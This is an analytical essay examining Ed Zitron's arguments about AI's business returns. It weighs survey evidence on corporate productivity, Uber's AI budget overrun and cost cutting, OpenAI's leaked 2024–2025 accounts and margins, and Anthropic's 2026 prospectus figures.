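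A respondent whose company earns $100 million could truthfully answer "yes" to this question if AI had added $50,000. Nobody audited the answers, and many respondents would not have seen their company's calculation, if it had made one. A "no" could come from a company that lost money on AI, broke even, or had a gain that nobody traced. The survey therefore cannot show the average return, or even whether it is above zero. It does show that most respondents, in a sample with many large companies and nearly universal AI use, could not point to a gain in profit. The share answering "yes" also stayed flat over a year in which the proportion of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots rose from 38% to 44%, which is some evidence against the expectation that profit follows use.

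McKinsey's survey also provides evidence against Zitron's theory that AI impresses only managers who are remote from the work. About 80% of AI users said it had improved their own productivity, with little difference between ranks. Staff and middle managers did report more harm, such as stress or pressure to take on extra work (47%, against 31% of executives and senior managers). The agreement between ranks doesn't prove that the gains are real, since people can misjudge their own productivity, as METR's programmers did with their speed.

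*The GenAI Divide* (July 2025), from MIT's NANDA project, reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 public AI projects. Critics said the sample was small and unrepresentative. They also objected to the definition of success, which required a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, with the return measured six months after a pilot.

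In the report's own breakdown, 60 of every 100 organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20 had run a pilot and five had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80 that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots, 50 in 100 had run a pilot and 40 had gone on to use them. The report is reasonable evidence that custom AI projects often stalled in early 2025, but it doesn't show that 95% of pilots lost money.

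Later, larger surveys also found limited gains. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey of 951 companies by the consulting firm Bain. Of the companies that had measured their cost savings from AI, nearly 40% saved less than 10%, after aiming for 11% to 20%. A saving of 9% misses that target but may still be a good return, depending on what the AI cost. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. I would give this result more weight than McKinsey's 37% because the researchers chose firms to represent each economy.

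The most favourable evidence comes from company accounts. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms. Because successful firms may be quicker to buy AI, the researchers estimated each firm's likelihood of adopting it from the behaviour of similar American firms. They concluded that adoption raised output per worker by about 4%. That estimate covers all kinds of AI, not only the language models that Zitron writes about, and it measures output per worker rather than profit.

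Gains of a few per cent would be hard to see in one company's results. Suppose a company has $1 billion in revenue, $900 million in costs and a $300 million payroll. If AI saved 3% of working time, as the Danish workers reported, and the company cut its payroll by the same share, its profit would rise from $100 million to $109 million before paying for the AI. Profits often move by more than that because of a price change or a bad quarter. Zitron is right that companies have not shown a clear return in their profits, but most couldn't show a return this small even if they were getting one.

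### Uber's AI bill

Uber is a good test because it used AI heavily and paid by the token. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already", though that budget was for the whole year. Much of the money had gone on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Uber had urged its engineers to use such tools as much as possible and ranked the engineers on a leaderboard by usage.

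*Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the company's president, Andrew Macdonald, who said in May that it was "very hard to draw a line" from Uber's AI usage figures to, say, 25% more useful features for customers. He allowed that more might be getting built, but said "that link is not there yet". Zitron thinks effectively every company's experience is like this.

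The leaderboard fits Zitron's theory of management, since it rewarded engineers for spending money whether or not anything came of it. But the overrun shows only that Uber forecast its usage badly, because a company can overspend on something worth buying. Macdonald, an executive, also asked Zitron's question in public, which would be surprising if executives were as taken in by AI as Zitron describes.

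Uber then tried to control the cost. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, reported that between February and August the number of employees using AI agents each week grew sevenfold and their requests to the models grew 9.4-fold, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. Engineers sent simpler jobs to cheaper models, limited how much text an agent carries from one step to the next, and showed each user a running total of the cost on screen.

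One change, storing conversations for an hour instead of five minutes, shows how much of Uber's early bill was waste. An agent resends the whole conversation with every turn. The supplier can store a copy and charge a tenth of the normal price to read it again. Storing the copy costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Engineers often paused for longer than five minutes, so the copy expired and Uber had to pay to store it again. Ignoring the new text added at each turn, five turns separated by pauses of between five minutes and an hour would cost 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 units with five-minute storage and 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 units with one-hour storage, which is 62% less for the same help.

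With the model held constant, Uber's cost per thousand requests fell by almost 34% from its April peak. The same budget would then cover about 1.5 times as many requests, far short of 9.4 times. The rest must have come from cheaper models or from growth before April, when the bill was still rising. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the biggest saving probably came from the move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An automated code review at Uber cost $2.50 with the most expensive model from a leading laboratory and at most $0.30 with an open-weight one.

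By August, agents contributed to more than 70% of the code changes Uber's engineers submitted. Uber now tracks what each accepted change costs and how often someone has to reverse one, which is a better guide than a leaderboard of token use. But Medisetty published no revenue or profit figures, so the link Macdonald was looking for in May is still missing from the public record.

In September, Uber cut about 3,300 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that AI had partly led to "real tailwinds" in productivity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Uber's CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price*). He had explained the cuts mainly as a way to reduce layers of management, so they are weak evidence of a return on AI. He also promised to use some of the savings to lower prices. If Uber does that, some of any gain from AI will go to passengers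 and won't appear as profit.

### When saved time doesn't cover the bill

In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, Zitron estimated what a company with 100 engineers would pay if it moved from $200-a-month subscriptions to metered prices. The subscriptions cost $240,000 a year. At $10 of tokens per engineer per day, the bill would be $365,000, and at $40 a day it would exceed a tenth of the engineers' salaries, which he set at $125,000 each. But he assumed that engineers would use tokens 365 days a year. With 230 working days, $10 a day comes to $230,000, slightly less than the subscriptions, and $40 a day comes to $920,000, or about 7% of salaries. Anthropic's documentation gave an average of $6 a day. Zitron called that "a silly number for anybody coding" and cited individual users who had spent hundreds of dollars a day.

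Whether any of these bills is too high depends on what the company gets for it. Suppose an engineer costs her employer $80 an hour. An agent saves her five hours a week, but checking its work takes two, so she gains three. Those three hours are worth $240 if she fills them with work as valuable as the rest of her week, and $120 if half of that time is wasted.

| Token cost per working day | Token cost per week | Weekly gain if she uses all three hours well | Weekly gain if she uses half of them well |
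|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $30 | $210 | $90 |
| $40 | $200 | $40 | −$80 |
| $100 | $500 | −$260 | −$380 |

In general, the weekly gain is *uw*(*s* − *r*) − *t*, where *s* is the hours saved, *r* the hours spent checking, *w* the cost of an hour of work, *u* the share of the freed time that goes to useful work, and *t* the token bill. If tokens cost $40 a day, the engineer is faster but her employer may still lose money, and her time sheet would look the same whether it gains or loses.

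Companies know *t* to the cent but often have little idea of *u*. Amy Webb, a consultant whom Lichtenberg interviewed, asks nearly every chief executive she meets where they would put 10% of the company's capacity if AI freed it tomorrow. She says none has given her an answer. The checking time, *r*, can also fall to someone else. One of her clients found that slide presentations took a day to prepare instead of a week, and that the same team then received five times as many. Zitron reports that AI-written code added 29,000 hours a month to reviewers' work at the property company Zillow.

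An average can also hide waste. Engineers competing on a leaderboard will run the valuable jobs first and then keep going, so their later spending may achieve nothing even when their earlier spending was worthwhile. McKinsey's respondents seem to be learning this, as about one in five said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Costs had limited the use of coding agents about three times as often among the 6% who reported the largest profits from AI as among the rest, presumably because that 6% use the agents more.

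Falling token prices lower *t* only if usage stays steady, and it hasn't. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cited a Bain estimate that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. On those figures, spending would have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level. Buyers may have got good value for the extra spending. Their bills would rise further if suppliers are now charging less than the service costs to provide.

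### Delayed gains or none

Economists who expect larger returns argue that firms have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology. Their usual example is the electric motor, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations, when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the floor to suit the work.

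The email experiment fits this account. A worker can answer her own messages faster without anyone's permission, but she cannot cancel the weekly meeting or remove an approval step. McKinsey's survey fits it too. Nearly three quarters of the respondents with the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money, and McKinsey has an interest in the finding because it sells advice on redesigning work.

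Zitron dismisses all of this. He forbids supporters to say "will" or "could", and points out that they have been saying "early days" for nearly four years. His objection is fair in one respect, because a delay with no end date can excuse any result. The claim that gains are delayed can be tested only if it predicts something that would not happen if the gains never came.

If firms need years to adapt to AI, those in their fourth year of using it should outperform similar firms that never adopted it by more than first-year users do. Researchers could check this in audited accounts, as long as they subtract the cost of tokens and reorganising. If fourth-year users do no better than first-year users, slow adaptation is a poor explanation for a lack of gains.

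A company with many branches could test the delay theory more precisely by giving every branch the same AI tools and redesigning the work in a random half of them. If the theory is right, the redesigned branches should earn more after costs and the others should gain little. If neither group gains, a lack of reorganisation doesn't explain the missing gains. Researchers would also have to track prices and wages, because competition can shift the gains to customers or staff.

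The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues questioned expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the following three years, or by about the start of 2029. That gain is too small to see in any one firm's accounts, but researchers could detect it across thousands of firms.

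## OpenAI's accounts

AI looks like a better purchase if suppliers sell it for less than it costs them to provide. OpenAI is a private company and publishes no accounts, so until June 2026 outsiders could only estimate whether it did this. Then a source gave Zitron its audited financial statements for 2024 and 2025. He told readers he had a story that would "possibly burst the AI bubble", according to Obsolete, and shared the figures with the Financial Times. He published them on 15 June in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The newspaper confirmed the figures with people familiar with the matter and ran its own report, *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*.

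| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |

Revenue grew 3.5-fold and beat OpenAI's target of $10 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026). The operating loss grew 2.4-fold. About half of the $34 billion in costs, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. Zitron thinks the largest part of this, $10.59 billion booked as research and development, paid for training models. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, was also a customer and paid it $867 million, nearly 7% of OpenAI's revenue.

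The bubble did not burst. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that the numbers looked bad by any normal standard but that she found nothing in them that people did not already roughly know.

### The $38.5 billion loss

Zitron's headline compares OpenAI's net losses of $38.53 billion in 2025 and $5.09 billion in 2024. Most of the difference between the 2025 net loss and the operating loss comes from a $41.55 billion charge, which he attributes to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company that year. Investors had given OpenAI money in return for rights that could later turn into shares. A company may have to record such rights as a liability at their current value. As OpenAI became more valuable, so did the rights, and the accounts show the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company.

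Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) ignored charges of this kind in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They reasoned that the charges affect how investors divide the profits but not how much the products earn.

The net loss was $60.35 billion, including the charge and some smaller items such as interest. Zitron wrote that OpenAI lowered this figure by "removing" $17.87 billion and $3.95 billion in costs, and that he could not tell what a similar entry for 2024 meant. Entries with these names normally assign part of a loss to outside investors who own a share of the group's subsidiaries. The costs remain, but the parent company's owners bear only $38.53 billion of the loss.

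"Nearly 8X" is therefore correct, but it doesn't describe well how the business changed. The operating loss is a better guide, and at $1.60 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue, it is large enough to worry about even without the extra charge.

### What it costs to serve customers

Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, thought the leak had hurt Zitron's case more than it hurt OpenAI. Lovely is also a critic of the industry, and his book is meant to explain how to stop it. He pointed out that Zitron had argued for years that AI companies lose money on the customers they serve. In September 2025 Zitron wrote that the computing an average user consumes costs far more than the user brings in. That November he said on a podcast that inference alone cost OpenAI "two or three times what they are making in revenue."

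On 2025 revenue, that would have meant $26 billion to $39 billion of inference. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion, including $7.5 billion in cost of revenue.

Lovely cares about gross margin because, as with Fernwood, growth can cover a company's other costs only if that margin is positive. At OpenAI's 2025 margin, another $1 billion of revenue would leave about $430 million for research, marketing and administration. A company with a positive margin *m* and other operating costs *F* breaks even when revenue reaches *F*/*m*.

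OpenAI's other costs were $26.5 billion in 2025, so it would have broken even at about $62 billion of revenue, nearly five times its actual revenue. Lovely claimed only that Zitron had been wrong about the margin, and that someone who comments on AI finances for a living should have known better. He did not say that OpenAI would break even, or even that it had a good business model.

The audited revenue also contradicts one of Zitron's estimates. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* notes that he had put OpenAI's sales in the first half of 2025 at "a mere $2.27 billion" and accused everyone else of inflating them. To reach the audited total from there, OpenAI would have needed $10.8 billion in the second half. Sevilla and colleagues report that July was the first month its revenue exceeded $1 billion, and TechSpot reports that monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of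 the year. If revenue grew steadily between those points, it came to roughly $8 billion to $9 billion in the second half and $4 billion to $5 billion in the first, about twice Zitron's figure.

Lovely described the margins as "positive and improving", but it is less certain that they were improving than that they were positive. Muppidi (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts*, gave a higher figure for 2024 and a lower one for 2025. By those figures, the margin fell from 40% to 33%, when OpenAI had forecast 46%. Demand had exceeded the company's plans, and it had to rent extra servers at short notice, which costs more than reserving them. The two sets of figures must define the cost of serving customers differently, but both show positive margins in both years.

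### Where the cost of free users goes

A company's gross margin depends on which costs it includes. About 95% of ChatGPT's 910 million weekly users paid nothing when Muppidi wrote in February, but their questions still use computing. By OpenAI's own figures, inference cost it $8.4 billion in 2025, with $4.5 billion spent on paying users and $3.9 billion on the rest. A company can count the $3.9 billion as a cost of revenue, or it can treat free use as advertising and book it under sales and marketing. The second method gives a much higher gross margin but the same operating loss.

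The Information reported in spring 2026 that some AI start-ups book part of their inference costs as marketing. Zitron wrote in *The OpenAI Bubble* (Where's Your Ed At) that Anthropic "hides inference costs in sales and marketing" and faces the same economics as OpenAI. Several of Lovely's readers suspected OpenAI of hiding costs this way too.

The most direct evidence is against them. Lovely replied in the comments on Obsolete by quoting a report in The Information that OpenAI includes free users' inference in its cost of goods sold (another name for cost of revenue) "by default", and that Anthropic does not. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) also places free use inside the gross margin, although it uses the 33% figure and a smaller estimate of the cost, $2.9 billion. The leaked statements offer some support for this too. Only $527 million of OpenAI's marketing costs went to Microsoft,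 its main supplier of computing, so if marketing contains the full $3.9 billion, OpenAI must have bought most of that computing from other suppliers.

But the $8.4 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on inference is more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in its audited statements. OpenAI also paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion, which Sevilla and colleagues note would also go in the cost of revenue under standard accounting. If OpenAI put it there, only $4.9 billion is left for inference and everything else, which is close to the cost of serving paying users alone. Sevilla and colleagues had inferred from a jump in reported marketing costs that OpenAI counted the cost of free use as marketing. The Information may have been describing management accounts that follow different rules from the audited ones.

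It is possible to put limits on how much this matters, even without knowing the answer.

| What counts as the cost of serving customers in 2025 | $ billion | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue as OpenAI reports it | 7.50 | 43% |
| The same, plus $3.9 billion for free users | 11.40 | 13% |
| The same, plus all sales and marketing instead | 13.23 | −1% |

The last row shows the worst case, in which all marketing spending is hidden inference cost. This is too harsh, because it counts television advertisements and salespeople's wages as costs of running the models. Even so, OpenAI comes within about $160 million of breaking even. Moving items between these lines cannot make inference cost two or three times revenue, as Zitron claims it does.

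One of Lovely's readers noticed a different problem, which is that OpenAI's marketing expense grew faster than its revenue in 2025. It rose fivefold while revenue rose 3.5-fold, going from 30% of revenue in 2024 to 44% in 2025. PitchBook estimates that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, so some of this spending only replaces people who left. Growth is getting more expensive if the marketing line is mostly marketing, but if it is mostly inference for free users, the gross margin looks better than it is.

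### The cost of the next model

According to Lovely, Zitron replied that training costs should count towards the gross margin. One reader defended this view, arguing that research is part of the cost of the product because OpenAI would lose its customers if it stopped producing new models. Adding 2025's research costs to the cost of revenue gives a gross margin of about minus 104%.

Lovely correctly called this "a totally different argument". The earlier claim was that OpenAI loses money each time someone uses its models, and training costs can't make that true. But the new argument is better, because a model may lose its value in months, so OpenAI may not be able to spread its cost over decades as a factory owner can with a building.

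Sevilla and colleagues tried to measure this for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimated that all OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion over those four months and that inference cost about $4 billion, for a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research. OpenAI therefore did not recover even a conservative estimate of the model's development cost before replacing it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of its launch.

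These are estimates from press reports, and the choice of four months is arbitrary. Some of the research will also have helped later models. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though its conclusion is unfavourable to OpenAI. The conclusion also contradicts both companies' chief executives, who have suggested that each model earns back its own cost and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger one.

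Even if the chief executives are right, the company may fail. Suppose a first model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion after running costs. Meanwhile, the company spends $4 billion on a second model, which earns $8 billion while the company spends $16 billion on a third. Each of the first two models earned twice its development cost, but the company's annual loss rose from $2 billion to $8 billion. The first two made a combined profit of $5 billion, so the company comes out ahead only if the third earns more than $11 billion. Investors find out only at the end if it fails to do so.

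Lovely answers that revenue needs to grow faster than research costs, and in 2025 it did. Research costs rose 2.5-fold but fell from 211% of revenue to 147%. Zitron could reply that OpenAI's gross profit rose by $4.5 billion that year while its costs for research, marketing and administration rose by $16.7 billion, or $3.70 for each extra dollar of gross profit. Both calculations are correct. Which one better describes OpenAI's future depends on whether the company could slow its research without losing customers to Google or Anthropic, and GPT-5's short life suggests that it could not slow down by much.

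### Subscriptions and advertising

Zitron also calls OpenAI's subscriptions "doomed" and "loss-making". He points out that a subscriber can use $14,000 worth of tokens on a $200-a-month plan. The $14,000 is what OpenAI would charge a business for those tokens, not what it costs OpenAI to generate them. The research firm SemiAnalysis assumed that tokens sell for four times what they cost to generate, which DSHR's Blog (2026) considers implausible. On that assumption, a subscriber who uses the maximum costs OpenAI $3,500 a month, and the plan covers its costs if the average subscriber uses less than 6% of the maximum. If tokens cost half their selling price, average use must be below 3%.

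Gyms work the same way, selling more memberships than they have room for and relying on people not turning up. This seems to have worked for OpenAI so far. Inference for its paying users cost $4.5 billion in 2025, about a third of total revenue, and Muppidi reports that the share of revenue left after this cost rose from about 52% at the end of 2024 to roughly 70% by October 2025. These figures combine subscribers with businesses that pay by the token, so subscriptions could be losing money, but only if very high profits on everything else outweighed the loss. The danger is that agents will lead people to use flat-rate plans more heavily, since an agent can work through the night while a person typing questions gets tired and stops.

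OpenAI plans to cover the cost of its free users with advertising, which it introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026. It expected $2.4 billion from advertising in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030, according to figures from The Information that Zitron quotes. He compares these figures with a forecast by the market research firm eMarketer that all AI chatbots together would earn $1 billion from advertising in 2026 and $5.41 billion in 2030.

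*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in August its advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, or about $83 million a month. If sales had climbed steadily from nothing in February, OpenAI would have collected about $300 million by the end of August and would need more than $500 million in each remaining month to meet its 2026 forecast. It will almost certainly miss that forecast. eMarketer's forecast for 2026 looks much closer, though perhaps a little low, since OpenAI alone was already selling at that rate by late summer.

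Advertising could help OpenAI even if it falls short of the $102 billion forecast for 2030. OpenAI expected to spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, about a third of it ($4.8 billion) on free users. Advertisements had been on sale for half a year by August, and at that month's rate they would cover a fifth of the cost of free users. With about a billion users, the 2030 forecast would require advertising revenue of more than $100 a year per user, compared with $1 at the August rate. Sevilla and colleagues thought advertising might add between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any growth in users. OpenAI's forecast is almost seven times the top of that range and more than a third of the $284 billion in total revenue that the company projected for 2030.

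### Revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times what it was a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, a push into agents and "aggressive price cuts". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's business with other firms had doubled in the quarter and now brought in more than half of its revenue.

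The adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). As a share of revenue, it fell from 150% to 109%. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. That is far less than in 2025, but the loss shrinks only when the figure is below $1.

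The adjusted figure excludes the cost of shares OpenAI gives to staff. These cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that also draws on the Journal. With that cost included, the loss was $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue. This is the fairer comparison with the audited 160% for 2025, and it shows a smaller improvement than the adjusted figure does.

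OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue. That is four-fifths of the $62 billion it would need to break even if its other costs had stayed at their 2025 level. But in the third quarter of 2026 alone, its costs, including shares given to staff, came to $23.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what it spent in the whole of 2025.

In September, many outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion, a figure that was corrected to $50 billion in October. According to the sources in Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, whereas OpenAI normally counts only its own share. Some saw the correction as an admission that the business was weaker than its leaders had claimed, but, as in the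 Fernwood example, the choice of method changes neither cash nor profit. It was still a bad mistake to let the larger number circulate without an explanation, because people compared it with OpenAI's earlier figures, which used the narrower definition.

The more important news is that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Fortune relayed this report from The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), along with OpenAI's response that its revenue is "rapidly growing". Both descriptions can be true, depending on the periods compared. If monthly revenue stays where it is, the fourth quarter will bring in about $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third, because monthly revenue rose during the third quarter. Revenue for the year would be about $35 billion, 2.7 times that of 2025. But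 if monthly revenue is still flat in March, the first quarter of 2027 will show no growth over the fourth quarter of 2026. Two months are too few to establish a trend, though a long pause would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans.

### Commitments and the share listing

In July, Zitron counted $748 billion of OpenAI's future payments in the contracted backlogs of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and at least $70 billion more at smaller suppliers. The $748 billion equals about 15 years of OpenAI's revenue at the present rate. PitchBook puts total obligations at about $1.2 trillion, and Lovely gives $1.4 trillion for the deals OpenAI struck in autumn 2025. These larger totals include announcements as well as firm contracts, and some of the announcements led to little. Zitron stresses that Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was only a letter of understanding. The backlog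 is the better measure of what OpenAI owes, because he can't treat such deals as fictional when a supplier's share price rises and then as binding when OpenAI has to pay.

PitchBook expects OpenAI's committed spending on computing to rise to $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028, and says it will exceed revenue by then. According to Zitron, OpenAI projects revenue of $113 billion in 2028, which would require growth of about 80% a year from $35 billion in 2026. If revenue grew by 50% a year instead, it would reach $79 billion in 2028, which would not cover the committed spending on computing, let alone salaries.

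OpenAI has never claimed that it can pay for its spending out of its own earnings. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the company expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030. Sacra cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that the company projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow from 2026 to 2030. Zitron writes that OpenAI "intends to burn" over $852 billion in the same period. The two figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and his may be closer to total spending than to the shortfall that investors have to cover.

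Even the smaller figure, $278 billion, would be hard to cover. OpenAI had roughly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025. If it receives all of its $122 billion funding round and raises the $20 billion it is now seeking, the total will come to $167 billion. It would still need another $111 billion from lenders, new investors or a public share sale.

In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was considering delaying OpenAI's stock market listing while he held out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Zitron took this as a sign that OpenAI could not get such a price, and predicted that it would next have to raise money at a lower or modestly higher valuation. In September, Altman confirmed the delay and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

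Zitron's prediction about the price has not come true so far. The current round values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 47% more than its previous valuation of $852 billion, and OpenAI had completed the first $11 billion of the round by November. But he was right that raising money would get harder. In September, OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it expected, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December. The full $20 billion round would cover less than two quarters of adjusted operating losses at the third quarter's rate, although some of those losses are not cash.

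OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It will first have to publish audited accounts with notes explaining its main costs, and these should show how much of its inference bill it counts when calculating gross margin. Investors will then be able to see whether the margin stayed at 43% after the price cuts of 2026.

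## Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic has published its accounts for public investors, a step OpenAI has put off until 2027. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November in the largest stock market listing so far, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.5 trillion. One fund manager called the price "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

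Zitron had asked for these accounts in May, when he wrote in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that he could not wait for both companies to file and asked why Anthropic did not go public if it was so profitable.

### Losses and profits

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to the prospectus figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported a 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion. Anthropic therefore lost at least $1.74 for every dollar of revenue, compared with OpenAI's $1.60. An outside auditor has to check the annual figures in a prospectus, but the quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited.

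| Anthropic, 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |

The net loss for these nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of it came from the same kind of non-cash charge that increased OpenAI's net loss. Most of this charge was on notes that convert into shares.

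*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing reserved years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The rented computing is harder to exclude, because Anthropic needed it to serve customers and train models.

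Anthropic also publishes an adjusted profit, which excludes charitable charges and shares given to staff. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. On that basis, Anthropic's costs rose by about 94 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's rose by $1.24.

In May, Zitron argued that Anthropic's second-quarter profit, then still a forecast, depended on a temporary discount. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, with a reduced fee in May and June. The size of the reduction was not public, but if it was more than 39% of the full price, it accounts for the entire $974 million profit. Zitron also expected rising costs to eliminate the profit, and in the next quarter they did.

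But Zitron also wrote that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue and will do so "in perpetuity". Computing cost Anthropic $1.72 for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but 57 cents a year later. His estimates of the company's spending were also too high. In June, *The AI Industry Is Losing* put first-quarter spending at no less than $4 billion for inference and $5 billion for training. The accounts show total operating costs of $6.4 billion, including salaries.

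Zitron said in his July interview with Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic "do not pay their bills out of existing cash flow". Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used between January and September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion since its founding and still has $131 billion. He concludes that Anthropic "is profitable", which is too generous for a company with an operating loss of $1.26 billion over those nine months. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the company credited some of the first-half improvement in cash flow to when customers paid and when it paid suppliers.

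### Leaked and announced figures

Before October, outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances only from leaks and the company's own announcements. The leaked revenue figures were within 6% of those in the prospectus, but the leaked profit forecast was more than 40% too low.

| $ billion | Leaked figure | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | 4.5 | 4.585 |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 4.8 | 4.731 |
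| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 (forecast in May) | 10.9 | 11.555 |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 (forecast in May) | 0.559 | 0.974 |

Anthropic announced its revenue as an annualised figure, which it calls "run-rate revenue". According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), the company multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. The announced figure was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Four times second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, close to the May figure. Sacra's estimate for the end of October is $80 billion.

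### Sales through cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a share of the price. Anthropic counts that share as revenue and books it as a cost, while OpenAI normally leaves such shares out of its revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that Anthropic's method inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that leave the share out.

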